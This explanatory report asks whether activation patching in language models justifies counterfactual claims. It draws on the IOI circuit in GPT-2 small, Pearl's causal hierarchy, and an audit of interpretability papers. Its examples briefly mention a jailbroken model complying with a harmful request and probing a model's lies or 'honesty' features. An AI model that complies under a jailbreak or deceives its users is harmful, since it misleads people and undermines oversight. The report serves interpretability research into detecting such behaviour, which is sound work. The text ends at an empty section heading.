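# Do activation patching results justify counterfactual claims about what a model would have done?

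## What activation patching does and what a counterfactual claim says

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network contribute to its output. A researcher runs the network on one input and stores some of its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, then runs it on a second input and overwrites the matching activations with the stored ones. If the output changes, the overwritten part affects it. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) describes it as a central tool of that field, with uses that include locating stored facts and tracing how bias reaches a model's output. It is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation, as Heimersheim and Nanda note in *How to use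 and interpret activation patching* (2024).

Researchers often report a patching result as a counterfactual claim, which is a claim about what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. For example, they might say, "Without this component the model would not have lied." Whether that sentence only describes the experiment depends on what the experiment does to the network and what the sentence implies.

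### Inside a language model

The networks are mostly transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to sum to one gives probabilities, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If the logits differ by 3, one token is about twenty times as probable as the other.

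*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the computation between tokens and logits in terms that most patching work has adopted. Each token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The residual stream at the token's position is a running total that begins with this vector. Each layer has two parts, and both take their input from the stream and add their output back into it.

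The first part is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position a head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from that position and every earlier one, and turns the matches into weights. It then adds a weighted mix of what it finds at those positions to the stream at the current one. When most of the weight falls on one token, researchers say that the head attends to that token. The second part is the MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron), which passes the vector at each position through a layer of neurons and moves nothing between positions. One layer's work therefore comes to a sum:

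stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP layer

After the last layer, the network rescales the final total and converts it into logits.

Layers add to the stream rather than replacing it, so information can bypass any component. Even if a head outputs nothing, later components still receive what earlier ones wrote, and the original token vector still has a direct path to the logits that passes through no layer. Overwriting one head's output changes one term of the sum and leaves the other terms at that point unchanged. The later layers then compute their outputs from the altered sum, so a small edit can have large effects downstream or almost none.

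### The indirect object task

The best-known patching study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), examined GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. They built the prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 prompts the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to one in favour of the right name, and the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

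GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but the task is still a common testbed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the right answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and the results can be compared with an existing account of the mechanism.

A simple rule for solving the task is to list the names, strike out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together carry out roughly this rule. Such a set of components and their connections is called a circuit. They sorted the heads into seven classes, five of which matter most for what follows. The "S" in one of the class names stands for the subject, here John.

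| Heads | Where they act | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token Heads | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and write its position, which marks the name as a repeat |
| Induction Heads | the second "John" | produce the same signal by a different route, through the token that follows the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition Heads | the last word, "to" | attend to the second "John" and change the queries of the Name Mover Heads, so that these attend less to "John" |
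| Name Mover Heads | the last word, "to" | attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | the last word, "to" | take over the copying if a researcher removes the Name Mover Heads |

The two remaining classes are the Previous Token Heads, which the Induction Heads depend on, and the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the correct name.

### One experiment, step by step

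A patching experiment needs two prompts and three passes through the network, according to an account for non-experts in *PatchLens* (2026). Wang and colleagues ran one on the four S-Inhibition Heads to check that these heads steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. Here is how it works with the example sentence.

1. The clean run uses the prompt that shows the behaviour, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" averages 3.55 over the prompts in this experiment.
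2. The corrupted run uses a changed prompt in which the two names swap roles: the second half now begins "Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer is "John". The researcher stores the outputs of the four S-Inhibition Heads.
3. The patched run uses the clean prompt again. When the computation reaches the four heads, in layers 7 and 8, the researcher overwrites their outputs with the stored ones. Everything later in the network runs as usual on the altered stream.
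4. The researcher reads off the logit difference, still as "Mary" minus "John". It is now −3.16.

The model went from strongly preferring "Mary" to preferring "John" by almost as much, even though the prompt was identical. The stored outputs carried the signal that "Mary" is the repeated name, so the Name Movers attended to "John" and copied it.

Patching can only detect differences between the two runs, so how much a result reveals depends on the changed prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Activations from "The Louvre is in" help locate where the model handles the landmark, while activations from an Italian translation help locate where it handles the language. Wang and colleagues used this to separate two signals in the S-Inhibition Heads, the position of the repeated name and its identity. When they took the heads' outputs from sentences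 with random new names in the same positions, the logit difference fell only to 2.45. When they kept the names but swapped the first two, so that the sentence began "When John and Mary went to the store", it fell to −0.99. Position evidently affects the logit difference more than identity does. Adding 2.31 for position and 0.99 for identity, with the sign reversed for an inverted signal, approximated all six of their measurements with an average error of 7 per cent of the baseline.

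When the first two names are exchanged, "Mary" is the right answer to both sentences, and GPT-2 small almost always gets such sentences right. But with four heads' outputs taken from one sentence and everything else from the other, the model leaned towards "John". A patched run mixes two runs, and its output need not resemble the output of either.

The S-Inhibition experiment uses noising, which puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to see what breaks the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to see what restores the behaviour. The two methods can give different numbers for the same component. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. Wang and colleagues mostly used averages, reasoning that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the network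 may depend on a component's usual level of output.

Logit difference is used as the measure because it reflects the choice between "Mary" and "John". If a component raises both scores equally, say because it promotes names in general, its effect cancels out. Logits also suit the additive stream because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, while the same addition changes a probability by a lot or a little depending on where it started.

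### Structural causal models

To say what a counterfactual claim commits anyone to, most of the literature on patching borrows from the theory of causation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Its basic object is the structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients:

- outside variables, whose values come from factors that the model does not explain;
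- inside variables, whose values the model does explain;
- one function for each inside variable, which computes its value from other variables;
- a probability distribution over the outside variables.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. If the gas supply is on, the gas level equals the knob setting, from 0 to 3. If someone presses the igniter, the flame equals the gas level. If meat is on the grill, the flame determines how well it cooks, with 1 giving rare meat and 3 well done. With the supply on, the knob at 3 and the igniter pressed, the flame is 3 and the meat on the grill is well done.

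An intervention replaces a variable's equation in the model with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. Pearl's notation for setting the flame to 1 is do(flame = 1). Solving the altered equations gives a meat value of 1, which justifies the claim "if the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare". The knob stays at 3 because the change affects only variables that depend on the flame, and we don't need to explain how the flame came to be low.

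A language model fits the definition closely. The prompt is an outside variable, each activation is an inside variable, and the trained weights supply the equations. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, observes that neural networks are complete causal graphs in this sense: they fully explain how any valid input becomes an output. Patching a head amounts to a do-operation on its output. The survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, writes the quantity that patching measures, the indirect effect, as

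IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is the output measure, x the prompt, z the component, z₁ its value on that prompt and z₂ the value the researcher inserts. For the S-Inhibition Heads, the average effect is 3.55 − (−3.16) = 6.71.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues match these to seeing, doing and imagining. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask a question at each level about a language model that refuses harmful requests.

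- **Association.** Do certain activations correlate with refusal? Anyone who records enough runs can answer this without touching the model.
- **Intervention.** Does the model refuse more often, or less often, when a researcher sets those activations to a chosen value? An answer takes experiments, and it usually comes as a rate or an average over prompts.
- **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt, a jailbreak worked and the model complied with a harmful request. What change in its activations would have made it refuse that time?

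The second and third levels are easy to confuse because both involve setting something to a new value. In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl (2019) distinguishes them with a guessing game. A player calls heads or tails on a fair coin, winning a dollar if right and losing one if wrong. No experiment would find an effect of calling heads on average winnings, because either call wins half the time. But a player who has just won can say with certainty, "Had I called the other side, I would have lost." That claim depends on how the coin landed in that round, so it can't be inferred from the average effect of zero.

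Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all structural causal models, data from a lower level leave some higher-level questions open. This result applies to people who have data but lack the equations. Bareinboim and colleagues add in a footnote that anyone who has the mechanisms can compute the answer directly or simulate it.

### Computing a counterfactual

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a recipe in three steps for answering third-level questions once a structural causal model is in hand.

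1. Abduction: use what actually happened to work out, as far as possible, the values of the outside variables.
2. Action: replace the equation of the variable in question with the hypothetical value.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome from the altered equations and the updated outside variables.

An ordinary intervention lacks the abduction step, and a small example adapted from Pearl shows what that step contributes. A fire breaks out if, and only if, there is oxygen in the room and someone strikes a match. One fair coin determines whether there is oxygen, and another determines whether someone strikes a match. Someone who strikes a match knowing nothing else about the room starts a fire half the time. Now suppose we learn that there was no fire. How likely is it that there would have been one if someone had struck a match? The absence of fire rules out one of the four equally likely combinations,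 oxygen with a struck match. Only one of the remaining three includes oxygen, so the answer is one third.

The interventional and counterfactual answers differ more if a single coin flip decides both whether the room has oxygen and whether the match is struck. Forcing the match to be struck still starts a fire half the time, so the interventional answer is one half. But if there was no fire, there was no oxygen, and striking the match could not have started a fire, so the counterfactual answer is zero.

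### Two uses of the word

Interpretability researchers also use "counterfactual" in a weaker sense, to describe part of an experiment. Mueller notes that some apply it to an input whose correct answer differs from the original's. He applies it to any activation that a component would not naturally take on the given input, including zeros, averages and values from another prompt. Wang and colleagues call their altered sentences "counterfactual datasets", and Mueller and colleagues call the whole family of methods "counterfactual interventions". Every patching study is "counterfactual" in this sense by definition, so calling it that implies nothing about what its results establish. From here on, this report uses the word only in Pearl's third-level sense, for a claim about what would have happened in one particular case. "Corrupted prompt" means the changed prompt, and "patched activation"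 means the inserted value.

On one view, a researcher who patches a language model has the prompt, the weights and every equation, so rerunning the model with one activation changed computes exactly what it would have done on that prompt. Joshi and colleagues argue instead that patching yields second-level evidence about the effects of an edit on a set of prompts, and that a counterfactual claim also requires an account of what stays fixed when the activation changes.

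## The case that patching gives exact counterfactuals

No doctor can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A clinical trial compares a treated group with an untreated one and yields an average effect, but people differ in unmeasured ways, so the average doesn't show how the treatment affected a particular patient. Pearl gives the example of patients who recovered under treatment and would not have recovered without it. An experiment can't show how common they are, because nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment.

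A patient who has taken a drug is no longer untreated, so a researcher cannot observe what would have happened to that patient without it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that this problem does not arise for a language model. A researcher can run the model on a sentence, run it again with one thing changed, and compare the outputs, because the first run does not change the model.

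If the one thing changed is an activation, the second run gives the counterfactual itself, not an estimate of it.

### Networks as structural causal models

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind study of a language model with 7 billion parameters, states the premise in a heading: "the compute graph is the causal graph". A compute graph records which quantities a network uses to calculate which others. In most sciences a causal graph is a hypothesis, and researchers need evidence for each arrow, such as one from smoking to cancer. In a network, the arrows are steps of a program that anyone with the weights can read.

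McGrath and colleagues consider overwriting an activation identical to an intervention in a structural causal model. They describe this setting as almost the opposite of most causal research, because the investigator knows the causal model with complete certainty, down to each parameter, can carry out long chains of interventions quickly, and can read every variable at once.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives the example of a small network that turns an input X into hidden activations H₁, which it turns into further activations H₂ and then an output Y. X is random only because the researcher draws prompts from some collection. The network is deterministic, so once the input and the intervention are fixed, every activation and every output has exactly one possible value.

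Published patching scores have statistical uncertainty because they are averages over a sample of prompts and interventions. By a standard bound that Asiaee uses, estimating the average of a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence, requires 738 test runs. Measuring the effect on one prompt takes only one ordinary run and one patched run, and the result has no sampling error. Individual effects are therefore easier to measure than averages, whereas in medicine researchers can estimate average effects but not the effect on a particular patient.

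### Nothing left to infer

Pearl's recipe for a counterfactual starts with abduction, which uses the evidence to work out the outside variables. If u stands for a possible setting of those variables, the recipe amounts to a weighted sum:

P(Y would have been y | evidence) = Σᵤ P(u | evidence) × [Y = y when z is set to z₂ in setting u]

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. In the match and oxygen example, the answer was a fraction only because nobody knew whether the room had oxygen. If someone had measured it, the answer would have been yes or no.

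Sometimes the evidence completely determines the outside variables. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) gives an example in which three observed values, X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, leave only one possible setting of those variables. It follows with certainty that Z would have been 3 if Y had been 3. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also notes that counterfactuals can be deterministic, and stresses that abduction, action and prediction define what a counterfactual is in a structural causal model. If that is right, a computation that carries out these three steps needs no further argument to count as a counterfactual.

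For a language model, u is the prompt. The researcher knows the prompt, so one term in the sum gets all the weight. The prompt also determines the model's actual output, so observing that output adds no information. Abduction is therefore trivial, overwriting z is the action, and running the rest of the forward pass is the prediction. With the prompt fixed, the second-level question "what does the model output if we set z to z₂?" and the third-level question "what would it have output if z had been z₂?" have the same answer.

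Pearl says that to judge the sentence "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", we roll history back and rerun it with Oswald, for some unknown reason, not shooting. Historians can only imagine such a rerun, but anyone with a language model and a saved prompt can run the model again with a change.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) bases a general theory of interpretability on deterministic causal models, leaving out probability because the networks under study are deterministic. Geiger and colleagues write that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's small-scale variables "with perfect precision and accuracy", unlike those of the weather, brains or economies.

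In their terms, patching in a value from another input is an interchange intervention, which uses a base input and a source input. The researcher solves the network's equations for the source, records the values of some chosen variables, and then solves the equations for the base with those variables fixed at the recorded values. A network without loops has exactly one solution each time, so the result is unique. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on the S-Inhibition Heads, the clean prompt was the base, the corrupted prompt was the source, and the heads' outputs were the chosen variables.

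Geiger and colleagues remark that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. We still lack a description that people can understand. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully summarizes a complicated network, and it uses the network's counterfactuals as test data.

One of their examples is a task with two pairs of shapes. The right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. An obvious algorithm computes whether each pair matches, then checks whether the two results agree. Suppose the base input is two squares followed by a triangle and a pentagon. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False. If the algorithm's result for the second pair is replaced with the result from a source input in which that pair does match, the answer becomes True. To test whether a network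 works the same way, a researcher takes the activations that are supposed to hold the second pair's result and copies them from the source run into the base run. If the network also switches to True, the algorithm has passed one test. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree.

A mismatch in this procedure is evidence only against the proposed algorithm, because the patched run is what the network does. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) also defines its algorithms as deterministic causal models, and uses the phrase "counterfactual settings" for runs with a node held at a constant value.

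### An effect that patients cannot exhibit

Mediation analysis, the branch of statistics from which Vig and colleagues took their method, also supports the argument. It measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. To find the natural indirect effect, the part that runs through the aspirin, we withhold the drug from a patient and give as much aspirin as that patient *would have taken* on the drug.

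This is one counterfactual inside another, because it concerns the outcome without the drug if the mediator took the value it would have had with the drug. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says students need to imagine parallel worlds to understand such quantities. Pearl notes that measuring them would require testing the same patients twice, and that even careful randomisation of separate groups can't replace this.

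Suppose the drug cures everyone who takes it, and half of the treated patients get a headache and take aspirin. Untreated patients take no aspirin and don't recover, but half of them would recover if a trial gave them aspirin. If aspirin cures exactly the people who would have taken it on the drug, the natural indirect effect is a recovery rate of one half. If it cures exactly the others, the effect is zero. Every trial that assigns drug, aspirin, both or neither to separate groups gives the same results in both cases.

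*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states that the data contain no information about how a person's outcome under one treatment relates to that person's mediator under the other. Statisticians therefore rely on assumptions that no experiment can test. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) still calls those assumptions controversial and reviews ways to avoid them.

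In a language model, measuring how much of the effect of changing a prompt runs through one neuron takes three forward passes. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in versions of GPT-2 with prompts like "The nurse said that". In their example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. If "man" replaces "nurse", the figures are 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, and the ratio is 13.1. To find how much of that change runs through the neuron, they run the "nurse" prompt again with the neuron set to the value it had on the "man" prompt. They don't have to estimate that value, because the second pass computed it.

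They measured this for many components. In one test on GPT-2 small, which used sentences about people in various occupations, intervening on 10 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) applies the measure to grammar to find which neurons carry the effect of a singular or plural subject on the choice of verb. Both studies report averages, but they compute the nested counterfactuals separately for each prompt before averaging. If an experiment can produce the quantity that mediation theory defines as a counterfactual, it is hard to maintain that patching never gets beyond Pearl's second level.

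### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with one input x, two intermediate values and one output:

h = 2x

b = x

y = ReLU(h − 1) + b

ReLU, a common function in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The value b gives the input a second route to the output, much as the residual stream does in a transformer. Three runs are enough for a patching experiment with base input 1 and source input 0.

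| Run | h | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no intervention | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Input 0, no intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1, with h set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the patched run, h − 1 is −1, so the ReLU gives 0 and the output equals b. The patch lowers the output from 2 to 1. Changing the input from 1 to 0 would have lowered the output to 0, because the input also affects the output through b.

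The experiment shows that on input 1, if h had been 0 while the input and every other equation stayed the same, y would have been 1 instead of 2. This claim is exactly true, and it is about one particular case and something that did not happen in the original run. Even Joshi and colleagues, who object that patching lacks the structural model needed to go beyond the tested inputs, accept a claim of this form in their example about refusal: "For this forward pass, the intervention would have caused refusal."

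Small changes to the sentence make it false or leave it unsupported. "Setting h to 0 lowers y by 1" is false in general, because on input 3 it lowers y from 8 to 3, and on any input between 0 and 0.5 it changes nothing, since the ReLU already outputs zero. "If h had been lower, y would have been 1" is also false, because setting h to 1.5 gives 1.5. In this network the effect of h doesn't depend on b, because the last step only adds them. That isn't guaranteed in larger networks, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* warns that an effect measured in one state may not hold when another component changes.

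### What the argument assumes

The argument is sound for a single forward pass on a fixed input, if the variable being studied exists in the network and the researcher measures the model's output scores rather than sampled text. Many claims about language models meet at least one of these conditions only loosely.

A lie usually takes many tokens, each generated by its own forward pass with the earlier tokens as input. If a patch changes the first word of an answer, every later pass has a different input. The researcher also has to decide whether to keep patching during those later passes. Either choice can give a definite result, but the two choices test different counterfactuals, and "without this component the model would not have lied" could refer to either.

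Holding the input fixed is enough for questions about internal components, because these concern only what happens after the prompt enters the network. If the question is about the person or situation that the input describes, the causes of the input matter too. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, give the example of a network that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. High expenses can cause negative cashflow, so changing an applicant's expenses may also change the cashflow figure. In a case study on a US food assistance programme, they found that ignoring such links more than doubled the median number of causes reported for a prediction. By their causal model, 14.9 per cent of the reported causes were spurious. Knowing every weight in the network would not have exposed the error, because the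 error was in how the world outside the network was described.

For a counterfactual to have an exact answer, the variable also has to be one that the network computes, such as a neuron's activation, a head's output, or a direction in activation space. Geiger and colleagues handle directions by rewriting the activations in new coordinates, without losing any information, and then intervening on one coordinate. A counterfactual about an intention, such as "if the model had not been trying to deceive", has no exact answer until someone shows which activations, at which values, amount to trying. McGrath and colleagues are certain about the equations, but they concede that the parameters have no obvious meaning and that the right unit of analysis remains unclear.

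Finally, the prompt and the intervention determine the scores, but a chatbot usually picks each word at random, weighted by those scores. This random draw is an outside variable, so abduction is no longer trivial. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) infers only the noise behind a more abstract description of what the model did, instead of the draw for each word.

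## The case that patching supports only claims about interventions

Rerunning a model with one activation changed shows exactly how that change affects one forward pass. Published papers usually draw broader conclusions about what a component does or why a model behaves as it does. Joshi and colleagues, in a position paper for ICML 2026, argue that patching supports only conclusions about how an edit changes behaviour over a set of prompts. They call claims about what a model would have output on the same prompt under an unobserved intervention "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

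Joshi and colleagues raise two objections, which have different remedies. The first is that a researcher may have measured the wrong thing, for example an average effect when the conclusion concerns a single case. They call this a rung mismatch, after the rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation. The second, which they call an identification gap, is that a researcher may have measured the right thing and still be unable to choose between several explanations that fit the result.

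### Refusal, level by level

Their example of a model that refuses harmful requests shows which conclusions they accept at each of Pearl's levels.

| Level | Evidence | Conclusion it supports | Conclusion it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
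| Intervention | Setting the activations to a chosen value changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, a certain change in the activations produces a refusal | For this forward pass, the intervention would have caused refusal | The same change will work on other inputs |

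A single patched run can yield the conclusion they accept at the counterfactual level. Their codebook for classifying the methods in published papers lists "counterfactual patching" as a third-level method, with the example "For THIS prompt, had activation been x". Ordinary activation patching appears one level down. Both entries describe the same physical operation and differ only in whether the researcher asks about one prompt or about prompts in general.

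### The Eiffel Tower example

Joshi and colleagues nevertheless hold that standard patching does not establish a counterfactual, even for a single prompt. Suppose a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris". What would it have output if its layer-5 activation had been the one it has on "The Colosseum is in"?

They apply Pearl's three steps. The first, abduction, is to infer what about the model's internal state, beyond the recorded activations, led to "Paris". The second, action, is to overwrite layer 5 with the Colosseum value. The third, prediction, is to compute the new output while holding the background factors from the first step fixed. They write that patching performs the action but "lacks the structural model needed for steps (i) and (iii)".

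This is hard to accept for a forward pass, because the weights are the structural model and the known prompt leaves no background factors to infer. Joshi and colleagues themselves define the input as layer 0 and every later layer as a fixed function of the layer before it, which also leaves no room for background factors. Under that definition, overwriting the whole of layer 5 with its values from the Colosseum run makes every later layer identical to that run, so we know without running the experiment that the model must output whatever it outputs for the Colosseum. Overwriting only part of the layer, say at one word, does require a new run, because the other positions still carry information about the Eiffel Tower, but that run computes the prediction.

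Joshi and colleagues seem unsure about this themselves. Their open research questions include when activation patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in transformers, and they ask whether anyone can construct tasks on which the interventional and counterfactual answers provably diverge. The two answers coincide for output scores on a fixed prompt, but can diverge once the model samples its words at random.

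Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that two structural models can make the same predictions about every intervention but different ones about counterfactuals. Suppose a model lies on some prompt with probability 0.6, or with probability 0.4 if a researcher patches a certain head. On one occasion, without the patch, it lied. These probabilities don't determine whether it would have lied on that occasion with the patch.

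Suppose a model lies 60 per cent of the time without a patch and 40 per cent of the time with it, and that it lied in one unpatched run. One way to sample is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and produce the lie if the number is below the probability of lying, so the number in that run was below 0.6. If the patched run reuses that number, the model lies again only if it was below 0.4, and the chance of that is two thirds. If the patched run draws a fresh number, the chance of a lie is 0.4. Both procedures give the same overall rates of lying with and without the patch, so we can't determine which one to use by collecting more samples.

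Ravfogel and colleagues assume that sampling works by adding Gumbel noise, a particular kind of random noise, to each token's logit and picking the token with the highest total. They then infer noise values that would have produced the observed text, and generate the text again with the intervention and the same noise. In GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, they found that supposedly targeted edits had side effects. For instance, interventions on gender changed unrelated completions. They justify using Gumbel noise mainly by its long use in models of human decisions, and acknowledge alternatives. A researcher who saved the sampling program's random seed could replay the actual random numbers instead of inferring them.

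### What the weights leave open

The reply from determinism therefore defeats the Eiffel Tower argument. It does much less for the conclusions that people most often draw from patching.

Take averages. In one of their case studies, Joshi and colleagues write the result of a typical experiment on a set of components S as

average over prompts of p(y | do(S = patched value), x) ≠ average over prompts of p(y | x)

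where x is the prompt and y the output. The claim that a particular output depended on S is instead

output on x₀ with S removed ≠ output on x₀

for one prompt x₀. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, and 60 after a patch. Perhaps the patch turned 20 refusals into compliance and changed nothing else. Or it turned 40 refusals into compliance and all 20 cases of compliance into refusals. The average is the same, but on some prompts the patch has opposite effects in the two scenarios.

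Joshi and colleagues think that closing this gap requires a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. For a forward pass, the researcher only has to check the results for prompt x₀, which they already computed to get the average. Readers can't do this if a paper reports only the mean.

A related mistake is to treat a change in a score as a change in behaviour. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads with outputs from sentences with random new names, the logit difference fell, but on average the model still clearly preferred "Mary". It would usually be wrong to conclude that the model would not have answered "Mary" with the altered outputs, even though the experiment measured the effect accurately.

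A model's weights determine the result of every possible patch, but researchers know only the results that someone has computed. Even with a single source prompt, there are 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) ways to choose which of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads to patch. A researcher who has patched heads only one at a time and claims that one head's effect would survive a change to an earlier head is making a prediction, even though the network is deterministic. The prediction may well be right, and another run can test it.

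Counterfactual claims about concepts are harder to defend. The weights do not determine an equation for honesty, for example, so researchers have to specify how honesty relates to the activations.

Joshi and colleagues describe how labeling a feature can go wrong. Researchers often find an "honesty" feature by contrasting examples of honest and dishonest text. If the honest examples also happen to be more formal, the label "formality" fits the feature equally well. Suppose a researcher patches the feature and the model's answer changes from false to true. The patched run shows exactly what the model does under that intervention, but not whether the model would have told the truth if it had been more honest or if it had been more formal. Contrasting informal truths with formal lies would help by breaking the correlation, but the label would still be supported only for the contrasts that someone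 has tried.

### How often do papers overreach?

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the level of each claim's wording with the level of the method behind it. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5 per cent had wording that could imply more than the method supports. Most of these were one level too high, typically because they described a patching result in language such as "the circuit" or "encodes". This mismatch was no more common in abstracts than in the rest of the papers, so a shortage of space doesn't explain it.

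The figure depends heavily on which annotator interprets the wording. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original annotations, and humans reviewed 43 claims from 12 papers. When seven models repeated the task with a fixed prompt, their estimates ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. Agreement about the level of the claims was 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This was below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance for substantial agreement.

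The classification also has problems. "Encodes" is third-level language in the codebook, but the checklist at the end of the same paper lists "X encodes Y" under association. Interchange interventions are counterfactual in the checklist but one level lower in the codebook. The codebook also counts "the circuit" as a counterfactual claim because the word "the" suggests that there is only one. Whether a circuit is unique has nothing to do with what would have happened on a particular prompt, and an appendix to the paper says that claiming uniqueness without ruling out alternatives is not a rung mismatch.

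Some of the dispute between the two sides comes from using the word "counterfactual" for two kinds of claim. In another version of their abstract, Joshi and colleagues gloss counterfactuals as "predictions of behaviour on unseen examples". A single patched run can't support that kind of claim, which is about generalisation, but it can support a claim about its own prompt. The audit establishes only that authors often use wording that a reader could take to mean more than the experiment showed. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite the audit as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

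### When several explanations fit

Evidence identifies an answer when it rules out all the alternatives, or leaves only alternatives that are equivalent for the purpose at hand. An identification gap can remain even when a researcher asks a question at the right level and measures the answer perfectly. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up won't reveal the difference, however carefully a researcher does it, but a magnet will.

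*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws the same distinction. It accepts that a network and a collection of inputs form a structural causal model, so its argument doesn't depend on the equations being unknown. It separates the problem of measuring the wrong quantity from the problem of having several incompatible explanations that fit equally well. More precise measurement doesn't solve the second problem. For causal methods such as patching, the paper attributes that problem mainly to redundancy, where several routes through the network would each be enough to produce the behaviour. It recommends more varied interventions that could tell the routes apart.

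Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, press this objection against published work. They condense it into a slogan, "Validation is not identification." A validation metric shows that a proposed explanation agrees with some measurements. For patching, the metric is usually the size of the effect on a logit difference. An identification assumption is a condition under which that effect would show that the named mechanism is the cause. They list three for patching:

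- **Circuit completeness.** The components under study account for all the causal routes to the behaviour.
- **Pathway exclusivity.** The patch doesn't switch on parallel circuits that are normally dormant.
- **Metric sufficiency.** The measure of behaviour captures the property that the claim is about.

A claim about the effect of one patch on one output score needs none of these assumptions. If a patch lowered the score by 2, that result holds even if the patch switched on a dormant route. The assumptions matter when someone infers "this is how the model produces the answer" from "this patch changed the answer". Calling a set of heads *the* circuit depends on completeness, and saying that the patched run used the same route as the normal one depends on exclusivity. Metric sufficiency is easy to overlook. For indirect objects, the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" comes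 close to being the behaviour of interest. For deception, the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no" shows which answer the model favours, but not whether a wrong answer is deception or a mistake.

Lin and Liu follow econometrics, where researchers who claim that a policy had an effect must state the assumptions that let them infer it from the data. They might assume, for instance, that people who received the policy don't differ in relevant unmeasured ways from people who didn't. The comparison is imperfect because economists typically need such assumptions to learn the size of the effect at all, while a patching researcher measures the effect directly and needs assumptions to interpret it.

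### Two audits and a disclosure rule

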